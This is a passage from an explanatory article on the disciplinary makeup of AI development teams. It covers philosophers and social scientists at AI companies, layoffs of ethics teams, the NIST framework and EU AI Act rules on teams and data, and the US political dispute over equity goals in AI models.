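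Others advise from outside. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* reports a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company employed "hundreds of moral philosophers" when it wrote rules for ChatGPT. Moneywise's *Don't learn to code! AI will take your job* reports that OpenAI consulted them. Consultation is more plausible for that many people, and it gives them much less influence than employment. One philosopher described this kind of work in a comment on the Daily Nous list. He gives a model a moral dilemma, presses it on the weak points in its answer and sends the company a report. He wrote that the programming was "completely beyond" him.

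Hiring philosophers answers only part of the criticism of AI teams, because philosophy is not a social science. A philosopher can work out what "manipulation" means and when it is wrong, but finding out whether a chatbot manipulates lonely people requires experiments or interviews with users, which psychologists and sociologists are trained to conduct. A company that wants its model to avoid manipulation needs both kinds of work, to define manipulation and to test whether a measure captures it.

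Social scientists at AI companies have often worked in research groups separate from the development teams. OpenAI appointed its first chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, in 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic began publishing an index of how people use its models at work. Managers can learn a lot about a model's effects from such research, but mostly after the model's release.

Neither kind of hiring is a top priority for the companies. Epoch AI, a research group, found that over one year sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open positions and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Critics quoted by The Week suspect companies of "ethics-washing", or hiring philosophers to improve their image. In the University of Dundee's *From Dundee to Claude's constitution* (2026), the philosopher Oisín Keohane warns that "anyone selling philosophy as a guarantee is overselling it".

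Yoo and colleagues note that several technology companies closed or sharply cut their AI ethics and trust-and-safety teams in the layoffs of 2022 and 2023. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023, though it kept a separate office that set its rules for responsible AI. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team that November and moved most of its members to work on generative AI. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded two groups that worked on the risks of advanced AI, although these were not social-science teams. Specialists who are spread among product teams may get involved earlier, but they then report to managers whose main concern is the product, and they lose colleagues who would back them up.

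### What governments ask of a team

The United States and the European Union have both written about who should build AI, but neither requires teams to have a particular makeup. The main American text is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It recommends that a diverse team inform decisions about risk, and gives demographics, disciplines, experience and expertise as examples of diversity. It also advises organisations to prioritise opportunities for interdisciplinary work.

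In July 2025 the Trump administration told NIST, in its AI Action Plan, to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. This most directly threatens the advice about demographic diversity. NIST could follow the instruction and still recommend a mix of disciplines, because the reason for asking an economist or a doctor about a proxy is unrelated to that person's race or sex.

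The EU's AI Act encourages companies to adopt voluntary codes of conduct, which may include setting up "inclusive and diverse development teams". Its introductory text mentions gender balance and recommends that projects with social or environmental aims bring developers together with experts on inequality and discrimination.

The Act's binding rules on data could matter more. Providers of high-risk systems, which include many that assess students or job applicants, must state their assumptions about what their data are "supposed to measure and represent". The invented school's developers would have had to write down that a request for help represents a need for tutoring, and somebody might then have asked whether it does. The rule applies whatever the developers studied, but a team without relevant expertise could write down a bad assumption without questioning it.

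In the United States, people also dispute whether AI developers should pursue equity at all. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It argues that diversity goals make AI less accurate, citing an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders. Another order that December argued that Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false results to avoid different outcomes for different groups. Some supporters of this position also think it unjust to adjust a prediction for race, even to help a disadvantaged group.

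Defenders of equity goals reply that leaving the data alone does not make a model neutral. Davies and colleagues point out that only 19% of Wikipedia's biographies are about women, and that nearly every large language model is trained on Wikipedia. They answer the objection that such data simply reflect the web by arguing that somebody will have to deal with the bias eventually. If the company that trains the model doesn't, each business that uses it must choose between paying to correct the problem and competing with less scrupulous rivals who don't.

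The two sides disagree less about some cases than their language suggests. The makers of the software that predicted medical costs added health to what it predicted, which made it both better at finding sick patients and fairer to Black patients. Someone who cared only about accuracy could support that change. The conflict is real when groups differ in the outcome itself, as with a model that predicts income more accurately by using race and gender. Training in a social science can't settle that conflict. The July order settles little here because it covers language models that federal agencies buy, and most of the systems that score patients, students and borrowers are neither language models nor bought by federal agencies.
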